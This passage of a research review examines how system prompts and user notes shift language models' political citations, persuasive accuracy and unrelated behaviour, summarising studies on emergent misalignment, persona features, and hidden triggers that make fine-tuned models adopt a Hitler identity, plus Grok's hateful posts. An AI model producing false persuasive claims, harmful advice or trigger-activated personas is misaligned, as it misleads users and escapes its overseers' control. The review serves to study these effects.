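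On this view, part of the left lean that audits find arises because models tailor their answers to an academic they assume is asking. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that a model's description of what the asker wants may have little to do with how it produces its answer. When they told the models that the asker was a university researcher, the results stayed within five percentage points of the baseline. This could be because the models had already assumed it, or because an academic asker has no special effect on their answers.

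Some evidence also suggests that the test format does not fully explain the lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which the lean remained after controls for prompt sensitivity, though it also cites work showing that models take both left-wing and right-wing positions depending on the topic. PoliticsBench used role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire, and seven of its eight models still leaned left. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale as the role-play continued. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the baseline lean is real in the sense that it recurs on all three of their questionnaires.

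Although questionnaires are therefore a poor way to establish what a model's politics "are", they are reasonable for testing whether a change in the prompt changes its answers, because a distortion that affects both conditions equally cancels out in the comparison. The size of the change is less reliable, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a full step on the scale or hide a change in emphasis that would be obvious in prose. The 88 per cent figure from Bućan and colleagues is therefore not an estimate of how much a system prompt matters in an ordinary conversation.

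### Accuracy when a model has to persuade

A model's political stance can change without its answers becoming less accurate. It can argue for lower taxes using true statements, or support a moderate position using false ones. To measure accuracy, researchers have to collect open-ended answers from the model and check the claims in them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured the factual accuracy of models instructed to persuade people on political issues. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. A separate model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. In a sample, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

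Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, moral arguments or a focus on information. The information strategy, which asked the model to present many high-quality facts and a lot of evidence, was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the models less accurate.

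| Model | Accurate claims, other strategies | Accurate claims, information strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The number of false claims rose even faster than these percentages, because GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information strategy and fewer than ten under the others. That works out to at least nine false claims per conversation, compared with about two. A likely reason is that a model soon runs out of strong evidence for a one-sided case and continues with weaker material.

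The researchers also told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary information strategy and did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Asking GPT-4o for many facts thus reduced its accuracy more than asking Llama to fabricate information did, although the two comparisons involve different models.

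This suggests that a condition such as xAI's "well substantiated" may lead a model to give more evidence rather than better evidence. The comparison is loose, because xAI asked for substantiation, not for many facts, and did not ask Grok to persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test a model that simply answered questions, so their figures compare ways of persuading and do not show how much accuracy a model loses when it starts to persuade at all.

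Accuracy also varied by model. The share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version, a difference almost as large as the effect of the information strategy. The two versions were similar in size, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training. Grok 3, tested in the third study, was about as accurate as much smaller models.

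### Advocacy for candidates of the left and right

Political direction may also matter for accuracy. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for a candidate in a national election. In the American part, 2,306 people talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model's instructions required it to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers ran similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland.

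Most of the models' statements were accurate, but in all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the more left-wing one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, suggest that persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model may have learned fewer accurate arguments for one side, or it may repeat errors that are more common in the available arguments for that side.

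Either explanation would matter for source-trust instructions, because it would mean that identically worded instructions can affect accuracy unequally. However, the comparison covers only six candidates, and the results for Trump, Pierre Poilievre and Karol Nawrocki may not apply to conservative positions in general. The models also made false claims even though all of them were instructed to be factual, which shows the limits of such an instruction.

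*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) came closer to testing source trust. It used two fact-checking chatbots built from the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning outlets, and each had a system prompt with a matching ideology. In two studies, 705 Americans used the chatbots to check political headlines, half of which were false.

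The left-leaning chatbot correctly judged 90 to 91 per cent of the false headlines and 88 to 91 per cent of the true ones. For the right-leaning chatbot, the figures were 85 to 91 per cent and 80 to 86 per cent. The gap is modest given how different the sources were. But both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and the researchers took the false headlines from such sites. Both chatbots could therefore often find the correct verdict, so the experiment probably understates the harm that a narrow choice of sources can do.

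He and colleagues changed the sources and the system prompt together, so their results don't show which change caused the gap. The gap may also reflect missing coverage more than false reporting. A chatbot could answer "unverifiable" as well as "true" or "false", so it might fail on a true headline because none of its permitted outlets had reported the story.

Users' trust in headlines shifted toward the chatbot's verdict whether or not it was right. Their trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the chatbot confirmed it, and fell by about as much when the chatbot rejected it. Their trust in false headlines rose by between 0.3 and 0.5 points when the chatbot confirmed them.

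## Experiments on which sources a model cites

The experiment with left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots could not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the outlets. In October 2026, Hagar kept the search results fixed and changed only a piece of hidden text. The experiment used the software package TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), which runs a model inside an open-source program that supplies the model's tools and instructions. Researchers can change one component at a time, and TRACE records everything the model received.

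### Fixed search results, nine notes about the user

Hagar asked five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, covering what their repercussions would be, whether fraud was likely to play a role, how voters could stay informed, whether recent stories might affect the candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool returned a fixed set of ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, according to AllSides, a website that rates news outlets by political lean. The tenth promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. For the El-Sayed question, it falsely attributed to him a belief about the September 11 attacks.

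The model received each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and could open the full text. Most of the articles had appeared in real AI systems' answers to the same questions in September.

Just before the question, the software inserted a short note about the user in a message the user would not see. Two notes named the user's party, and two named an occupation that leans towards one party (college professor or real estate broker). Three named a publisher the user liked to read, one each from the left, centre and right. Another described the user as distrusting the mainstream media. A note about a houseplant served as a placebo, and the tenth condition had no note.

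Hagar ran three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models ten times on every combination of question and condition, producing 3,000 answers. Each answer with a note had a matching answer without one, from the same model on the same question with the articles in the same order.

### The partisan balance score

To measure political lean, Hagar took the first three articles that an answer cited, subtracted the number from left-leaning publishers from the number from right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles counted:

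balance = (right − left) ÷ articles cited, up to three

Suppose a model without a note cites two left-leaning articles and one centrist article. Its score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. With a note, it replaces one of the left-leaning articles with a right-leaning one, and the score becomes (1 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0. If this happened in 18 out of 100 answers and the other 82 stayed the same, the average score would rise by 0.12.

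An answer that cites one right-leaning article and nothing else scores +1, the same as an answer that cites three. Hagar checked whether this mattered by dividing every score by three, and the main results held. Scores also depend on an article's publisher, not its content, so a plain report of a poll counts as right-leaning if Fox News published it. The false articles count for neither side.

### How the notes changed citations

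Without a note, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, with average scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Naming a publisher had the largest effect. It raised the publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. GPT-6 Luna cited the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8 per cent of answers without the note and 58 per cent with it. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles without the note, so it mainly moved the named publisher closer to the front of their citations.

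Identifying the user as a Republican moved the balance to the right by 0.12, while identifying the user as a Democrat moved it to the left by only 0.035, which is too little to distinguish from chance. As in the experiments on political stance, the models may have had less room to move left because they started on the left. Neither occupation had a clear effect.

The distrust note also moved the balance to the right by 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.16. The models may have treated distrust of the mainstream media as a sign that the user was conservative, or they may have skipped large outlets that AllSides happens to rate as left-leaning. The score can't distinguish between these explanations.

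The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models. Claude Opus 5.5's answers moved right by 0.17 under the distrust note, but they also moved right by 0.13 under a note about a houseplant.

### Citations of the false article

The distrust note raised the share of answers that cited the false article anywhere by an average of 6.3 percentage points, though the effect differed greatly between models. No other note had a detectable effect on this share.

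| Model | Shift in balance under the distrust note | Cited the false article, no note | Cited the false article, distrust note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.17 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.08 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.07 | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.14 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.19 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.22 | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 answers. The number of Opus answers citing the false article rose from 12 to 27, while the total for the other five models rose from 16 to 20 out of 250. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the rise for Opus is statistically significant. This is strong evidence of an effect in Opus, but weak evidence that models in general behave the same way.

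Hagar's checks support this caution. The note had no effect on the first citation and raised the share among the first three by only 0.7 points, so the increase came almost entirely from later citations. When Hagar dropped either the question on repercussions or the one on staying informed, the evidence for an increase became inconclusive. A different statistical model estimated the overall increase at 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero, but that estimate depends heavily on how the analysis treats language models that never cited the article.

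The number of citations per answer explains only part of the difference between the two companies' models. Without a note, the Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten articles on average, and the OpenAI models cited about three. A model that picked three at random would cite the false article in 30 per cent of its answers, but the OpenAI models never cited it, even when the same note moved their other citations to the right. A model can apparently adjust to a user's politics without lowering its standard for sources.

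### What the distrust note does and does not test

The distrust note was a user memory that described the person asking but did not tell the model what to do about it. A system prompt line such as xAI's "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" might have a stronger effect, because it is a command and comes from the deployer, whom models learn to obey ahead of the user. It might also have a different kind of effect. A model that reads about a distrustful user may look for articles that this user would accept, while a model given xAI's line has to judge the articles itself.

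After the sentence on distrust, the note also said that the user was "developing a theory about potential issues with the integrity" of the election. An article alleging organised voter fraud is relevant to such a theory whatever the user thinks of newspapers, so the experiment can't show whether the distrust, the theory or the combination led Opus to cite the false articles. Two more conditions, one with each sentence alone, would answer this.

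TRACE can vary the system prompt as easily as the memory, so a researcher could insert xAI's actual wording and keep everything else the same. Hagar used one neutral system prompt throughout, and none of the six models was Grok.

A separate experiment put user information in the system prompt and found almost no effect on citations. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with live search, about the positions of 13 American and Japanese parties. The system prompt described the user as a politically ignorant neutral, a well-informed progressive or a well-informed conservative. Across 3,861 answers, the models cited nearly the same mix of publisher types for all three kinds of user. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.02 in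 both countries.

This conflicts with Hagar's results less than it seems. Mochizuki and Noguchi grouped publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to plant false content with them, so the New York Times and Fox News would both count as media. A model could have swapped one for the other in every answer without changing the result. Their questions also asked for a named party's position, which gives a model little reason to choose different sources for different users.

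### Citing an article is not endorsing it

A model can cite an article to present its claim as true, to report that someone made the claim, or to refute it. Hagar's measure counts all three. In the El-Sayed example, a user who asks whether any recent stories could affect his election would benefit from an answer that mentions the false story about September 11, links to it and explains that fact-checkers have rejected it. The measure counts that answer as a citation of misinformation, just like one that repeats the story as true.

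The rise from 24 to 54 per cent for Opus therefore does not show that it endorsed twice as many false claims. Opus may have been rebutting a theory that the note led it to expect. Checking this would require reading the sentence attached to each citation and classifying it as accepting, reporting or disputing the claim. Most of these citations appear late, which is compatible with either a closing warning about misinformation or a list of further reading.

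Even a critical citation can do harm because, as Hagar notes, it can lead readers to the article. The think tank FDD (2026) argues more broadly that AI answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite. On this view, a well-worded answer may hide a poor choice of sources, and users who click through to check a claim find more slanted material than the answer contained.

A model can also take a claim from an article and cite something else, or nothing. An audit that counts only links would miss this, so a low citation rate does not prove that a source had no influence. Measuring influence requires a different design, such as giving the model a fact that appears in only one document and checking whether the answer includes it.

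### The preferences models start with

All six models in Hagar's experiment leaned left before any note told them about the user, and earlier research suggests why. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked five models 1,340 questions about 2024 news events. For each question, they gave the model one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the event and required it to answer with citations. All five models cited the left-leaning articles more. The preference was modest. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which had the strongest preference, cited about 55 left-leaning articles for every 45 right-leaning ones.

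Most of the models' preference came from the outlet's name. It shrank considerably when Dai and colleagues removed the names, and largely followed the names when they swapped them between the two articles. GPT-4o identified an outlet's lean from its name alone in 99.8 per cent of cases, but identified an article's lean from its text alone in only 64 per cent. Conventional search algorithms showed no consistent preference on the same articles.

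Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when models chose among three articles instead of citing two. Swapping the labels between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets noticeably changed which stories the models picked. Smaller models had weaker preferences, perhaps because they had learned less about each outlet.

These experiments show that an outlet's name affects whether a model cites it, but they don't show that the preference is political. The name also indicates how accurate the outlet is likely to be, and AllSides rates political lean, not reliability. If the left-leaning outlets in a test have a better reputation for checking facts, a model that chooses sources only by reputation will look partisan. Dai and colleagues advise against hiding outlet names because a model without them may cite less reliable material. Schuster and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing their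 sources. The models they tested still preferred newspapers with a large circulation to those with a small one, so some of the preference is for a source's general standing.

Training can create such a preference even when the source is meaningless. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. One shop in each pair had the better product in 80 per cent of the training examples. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time when the two products were equally good, because they had learned to use its name as a shortcut for quality. Models could learn a similar shortcut for news from raters who prefer answers based on well-known newspapers, though no one has traced the preference for particular outlets to its origin. Khan and colleagues tested whether models favour outlets whose names often appear near the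 phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. This explanation failed because Fox News often appeared near the phrase but the models ranked it low.

An auditor cannot discover these preferences just by asking the models. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models stated the opposite of the preference shown in their answers in 38 of 195 comparisons.

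### Instructions to prefer or discount a source

The deployer's instruction has to work against these starting preferences, and general requests for neutrality do this badly. Dai and colleagues tried asking models for unbiased answers and citations, and separately tried asking them to analyse the political bias of each document first. In nearly all cases, the lean to the left grew. The models may have treated a request for unbiased sources as a request for reputable ones, and given even more weight to the outlets they already favoured.

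Giving a model a specific belief about a source changes its choices more than telling it that the source is irrelevant. In a shopping test with five models, Song and colleagues offered pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a retailer the model favoured and one from a retailer it avoided. A system prompt line stating that the source had nothing to do with the price changed how often the models chose the favoured retailer by at most 1.3 percentage points. A line stating that the other retailer usually had low prices reduced it by between 7 and 23 points. Qwen3.5-27B still preferred the favoured retailer after reading that line, choosing it about 74 per cent of the time, down from 96.

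xAI's line on media viewpoints resembles the second instruction more than the first, because it gives the model a belief about a kind of source instead of telling it to disregard the source. That is a reason to expect some effect. But the shopping prompt praised one named retailer, whereas xAI's line disparages a whole class of publishers, and a model has to decide which outlets belong to that class. Names can fail here as well. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons when they gave its name, but in only 53 per cent when they gave its account name on X.

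Models do not always keep to a list of approved outlets. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), the researchers selected ten outlets for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to use. They labelled 25 per cent of ChatGPT's sources, 62 per cent of Claude's and 99 per cent of Gemini's as "Other", a category that seems to include some answers with no source. Of the listed outlets, the models cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most. A deployer that needs to exclude an outlet would do better to filter the search results.

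The most direct test of an instruction to discount poor sources measured whether models used claims from those sources, not whether they cited them. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. In one example, an encyclopaedia entry gave a government institute's budget as $11 billion, and a short story gave it as $9.5 billion. The researchers instructed the models to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if no reliable source had the answer.

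When given both a reliable and an untrustworthy document, the models usually gave the reliable one's figure. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model repeated its claim more than 35 per cent of the time, and most did so almost always, even though the same models could correctly identify the less trustworthy sources when asked.

If this holds for newspapers, an instruction to distrust the press would matter most when the search also returns an alternative source, such as an official report or a popular post, and least when only newspapers have covered the story. But the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering did much better than the others, so newer models may follow such an instruction more strictly.

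## Experiments on spillover into unrelated behaviour

The experiments on stance and citations mostly measured behaviour that the prompt or note was about. Spillover would mean that a line about newspapers or political correctness also changed how a model answers someone who is bored, short of money or tired of their husband. Researchers often use questions like these because a harmful answer is easy to recognise and has no obvious connection to what they changed.

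Most of this research uses fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on a small set of examples. Few experiments change only the text the model receives, although these are better evidence about source-trust instructions.

### How one cue could select a whole character

The leading explanation of spillover, which Goedecke applied to Grok, is that a cue selects a whole character and not just one trait. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this idea most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, while noting that others had it before them. To predict how a speech or a forum argument continues, a model has to learn how different people write and what they want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

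On this account, emergent misalignment happens because every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model to write such code makes malicious answers more likely on other subjects too.

A system prompt could work in the same way. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 per cent of the writers in the training text are extremists, and that extremists describe themselves as "not afraid to offend" ten times as often as other writers do. About 9 per cent of the writers who use the phrase would then be extremists. A model that continues text in the voice of such a writer would sometimes produce extremist opinions, even though the phrase itself contains none. Post-training strongly favours the ordinary Assistant, so the real effect could be far smaller or absent.

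Some evidence supports the early steps of this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In the model OLMo-3, these directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and most could still steer the model's behaviour after post-training. Marks and colleagues also cite research in which system prompts, examples in the context and training data all shifted the same internal directions, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. That overlap is the main reason to think that fine-tuning results apply to prompts at all. But finding a direction for a single trait doesn't show that a model takes on traits in groups, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

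Goedecke bet that post-training was the main cause of the July 2025 posts, because they seemed too extreme for a system prompt alone to produce. xAI later attributed the posts to the prompt.

### Bad examples in the context

Afonin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, showed that narrow bad examples in the context can produce harmful answers to unrelated questions without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the effect worse.

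Liu and colleagues asked which features of the context matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions. The same advice appeared either as earlier exchanges in which an assistant had answered users or as documents to consult. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, and people who didn't know which condition each answer came from checked a sample.

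Across ten sets of advice, Gemini gave harmful answers to 30.6 per cent of questions after the finance exchanges and to 0.6 per cent after the finance documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent. The gap barely shrank on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical danger, health, crime or people in acute distress. For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, Gemini advised cutting off all communication with friends and family back home after the exchanges, but suggested learning a few phrases of the local language after the documents.

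Another experiment separated the content of the advice from the request to imitate it. Each figure comes from 128 answers to the full set of questions.

| What Gemini received | Harmful answers, finance | Harmful answers, sports |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless advice as earlier exchanges | 41.4% | 23.4% |
| Reckless advice as documents to consult | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| The same documents, with a request to continue their pattern | 66.4% | 53.9% |
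| Safe documents, with the same request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Description of a misaligned character, no examples | 68.8% | 42.2% |
| Description of a safe character, no examples | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini gave harmful answers when the context contained bad behaviour and presented it as something to continue. Bad advice alone had almost no effect, and a request to imitate good advice also had almost none. A description of a bad character, the condition most similar to a system prompt, was about as effective as examples of bad behaviour. However, the description included an explicit request for bad behaviour, which a line about media bias does not.

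The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers to 10.9 per cent of questions after the finance exchanges and to none after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect, and only when the examples stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. However, Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each model per condition, so they could have missed an effect of a few per cent. Several smaller open models mostly refused or became incoherent.

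The apparent source of the bad advice also affected Grok's answers. With an instruction in the context to continue the pattern, Grok gave harmful answers 35.2 per cent of the time when the finance advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but 1 per cent of the time when it appeared as the output of a tool, such as a search engine. Gemini's rates were 52.4 and 44.8 per cent. Grok's own earlier replies may therefore be a greater risk than what it finds in a search. This would fit the feedback loop suspected in the July threads if xAI presented Grok's old posts to it as its own replies. The company has not disclosed whether it did.

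Liu and colleagues also tested what is in effect a source-trust instruction. When they put requests to continue the reckless pattern in the user's message, some disguised as a system override, Gemini gave harmful answers to 40 to 56 per cent of unrelated questions. They then added a system message telling Gemini to treat the material as untrusted evidence, and none of its 105 answers for each combination of request and subject was harmful.

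An instruction about how far to trust some text can thus change answers on subjects that neither the instruction nor the text mentions. In this case, the change was protective. Removing cautions about X posts and search results is one suspected cause of the July posts. The experiment supports that explanation only indirectly, because it tested adding a caution rather than removing one, and the caution concerned deliberate attacks on Gemini.

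### Obedience as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that the model is only following instructions. If it is asked in context to take the same attitude as the reckless advice, a reckless answer about moving abroad is compliance rather than spillover. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction-following predicts their results, since an obedient model should give harmful answers only when the pattern it follows is harmful.

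They also looked for a mechanism inside one model, gpt-oss-20B. Its activity along one direction rose when it was given harmful material and asked to continue it. But steering the model along that direction did not control its harmful answers any better than steering it along random directions, so the direction may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

Grok may have posted hateful replies in hateful threads in July because it was following xAI's instruction to match the tone of the thread. That instruction is a less convincing explanation for its unprompted Nazi references.

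The explanations predict different behaviour towards polite users. If the model is following an instruction to match the user's tone, it should behave well when the user does, whatever the subject. If the instruction has selected a hostile character, some of that hostility should also appear in answers to neutral questions about code or health. One answer Grok 4.1 gave Liu and colleagues may be evidence of a broader character. After reckless advice and a request to continue in the same way, it recommended executing all criminals as soon as they are convicted. The answer is cruel as well as reckless, but it is a single example, and a request to copy an "attitude" is vague enough to include cruelty.

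To settle the matter, researchers would have to look for traits that the instructions neither requested nor implied. If a model told to be blunt is only obeying, it should not become worse at arithmetic or more willing to recommend fraud. Such changes would support the character account, though a long or confusing prompt might also make a model careless. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would help to rule that out.

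### Persona features in fine-tuned models

The best evidence for internal characters comes from fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one subject at a time. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

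To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Out of 2.1 million features, one they named "toxic persona" had the most influence on the harmful answers. In ordinary text, it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned versions. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the harmful answers.

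Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Because the faults varied by feature, the model does not seem to have a single "evil" character that any bad cue would trigger.

In a collection of real chats, three of the sarcasm features activated most strongly on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. A prompt that requests a tone can therefore activate features that make a model less accurate or less safe when artificially strengthened. Wang and colleagues did not test whether such a prompt activates them enough to affect accuracy. If it does, a prompt that permits offensive answers could change a model's factual claims as well as its tone.

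*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the model's rate of harmful answers to 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature normally responds to attempts to switch an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which suggests that tampering as such did not cause the harmful answers. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising produced harmful answers.

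The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The character account suggests that training on these stories should make a model worse, but it did not reliably do so. Training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material had an effect. The form of the training text therefore matters as well as its subject, possibly because answers in a chat format give more information about how the Assistant itself behaves.

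### Harmless sentences that act as triggers

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a fine-tuned model can look normal until a system prompt resembles something in its training. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chats and insecure code. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to eight standard questions were harmful, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When a system prompt asked only for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent with just 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture.

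One experiment trained GPT-4.1 to adopt a hidden identity. The training set contained 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Afterwards, the model behaved normally unless a user asked for that format.

Dubiński and colleagues asked the models their name, always in the unusual format, and varied only the system prompt. They also trained a second group of models with inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt during training gives an innocent reason for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to repeat it elsewhere. They used the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

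| System prompt during the test | Named itself Hitler, ordinary training | Named itself Hitler, inoculated training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Almost never |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the training run |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |

In the ordinary group, one innocuous sentence more than doubled the rate of the behaviour, and another eliminated it. In the inoculated group, that second sentence brought the behaviour back almost every time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could trigger it. A sentence's effect depended on the model's training, and sometimes more on shared words than on meaning.

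These percentages come from models that had already been trained on Hitler's biography, and the test always included the format that activates that training, so they don't measure how an ordinary chatbot would react to a request to be funny. Without the format, Dubiński and colleagues found no unusual behaviour. With a different inoculation sentence, the identity returned only under very similar prompts.

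The results give mixed support to the idea that a cue brings a whole character with it. When the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time, only 13 per cent of their answers to the eight standard questions were harmful, up from 6 per cent without a system prompt. In the ordinary group, harmful answers ranged from 3 to 19 per cent across the system prompts, with no clear pattern. A model can evidently adopt a character's name without most of the conduct expected of that character. The comparison is imperfect because a remark such as "hey I feel bored" offers little opening for a harmful answer, even to a model playing a villain.

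### The nearest tests of xAI's wording

The same study comes closest to directly testing how permission to offend affects a model. One of its system prompts described the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post. These match two of the three lines that xAI blamed for the July posts. Elsewhere the paper gives only the prompt's opening words, "You tell it like it is", probably as an abbreviation.

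Dubiński and colleagues gave the politically incorrect prompt to several versions of GPT-4.1 and asked the eight standard questions, including how to make a quick buck and what the model thinks about gender roles. The prompt did not make ordinary GPT-4.1 give harmful answers or affect versions trained on secure code, but it strongly affected versions trained on insecure code under the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Across all the system prompts tested, up to 31 per cent of these versions' answers were harmful. That maximum may come from a different prompt, since one of those tested explicitly asked the model to be evil.

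The null result for ordinary GPT-4.1 is good evidence that these two lines do not make every model broadly harmful. It is weaker evidence about Grok, which was trained differently, had a third line in its prompt that was also blamed, and was replying to a live thread it could imitate. The result also doesn't rule out a rare effect. If the lines caused one harmful answer in a thousand, 100 answers to each of eight questions would include no harmful ones about 45 per cent of the time, but a bot that posts thousands of replies a day would produce several. The measure counts only seriously harmful answers, so the model could have become ruder or slightly less accurate without changing the result.

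The strong effect in the inoculated models raises the possibility that permission to offend brings out harmful tendencies left over from training. If Grok had such tendencies, a line that was harmless in GPT-4.1 might not have been harmless in Grok, but this is speculation because outsiders can't inspect Grok's training. The prompt's meaning may not explain the whole effect. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant" also produced harmful answers in the inoculated models, perhaps because they resemble the evil prompt used in training. The politically incorrect prompt resembles it less but produced especially high rates of harmful answers, so its meaning probably mattered too.

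It is also unsafe to predict one model's reaction from another's. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how describing a person with any of 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, changed the answers of small open models. These effects were often predictable within one model. But when the researchers reworded the prompt, new measurements predicted its effects better than the old ones did in all six models tested. The study covered ordinary attributes, not harmful characters, but it is a reason to test the exact wording on the exact model.

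A limited literature search found no experiment in which a model is instructed to distrust the media and then tested on unrelated tasks. Hagar comes nearest, but the questions and the distrust note were both about elections, so the extra citations of false articles are not spillover.

A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by adding xAI's sentence about biased media viewpoints to an otherwise neutral system prompt, then asking the model for medicine doses, code, arithmetic and advice on personal problems. The control prompt would instead include a sentence of equal length about something trivial. A large effect would show up after relatively few answers, but an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 2 per cent would require about 2,300 answers under each prompt.

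## Audits of deployed systems

Outsiders can't edit a live chatbot's system prompt, but they can sometimes separate the prompt's effects from those of training, search and the question's wording, for example by switching search off, rewording the question or comparing two releases.

If six companies' models make the same mistake, the cause is probably in the web pages or training text they share, because the companies write their prompts separately. A slant in only one company's model could come from its prompt or its training, and an audit rarely shows which.

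### A forced choice in 479 races

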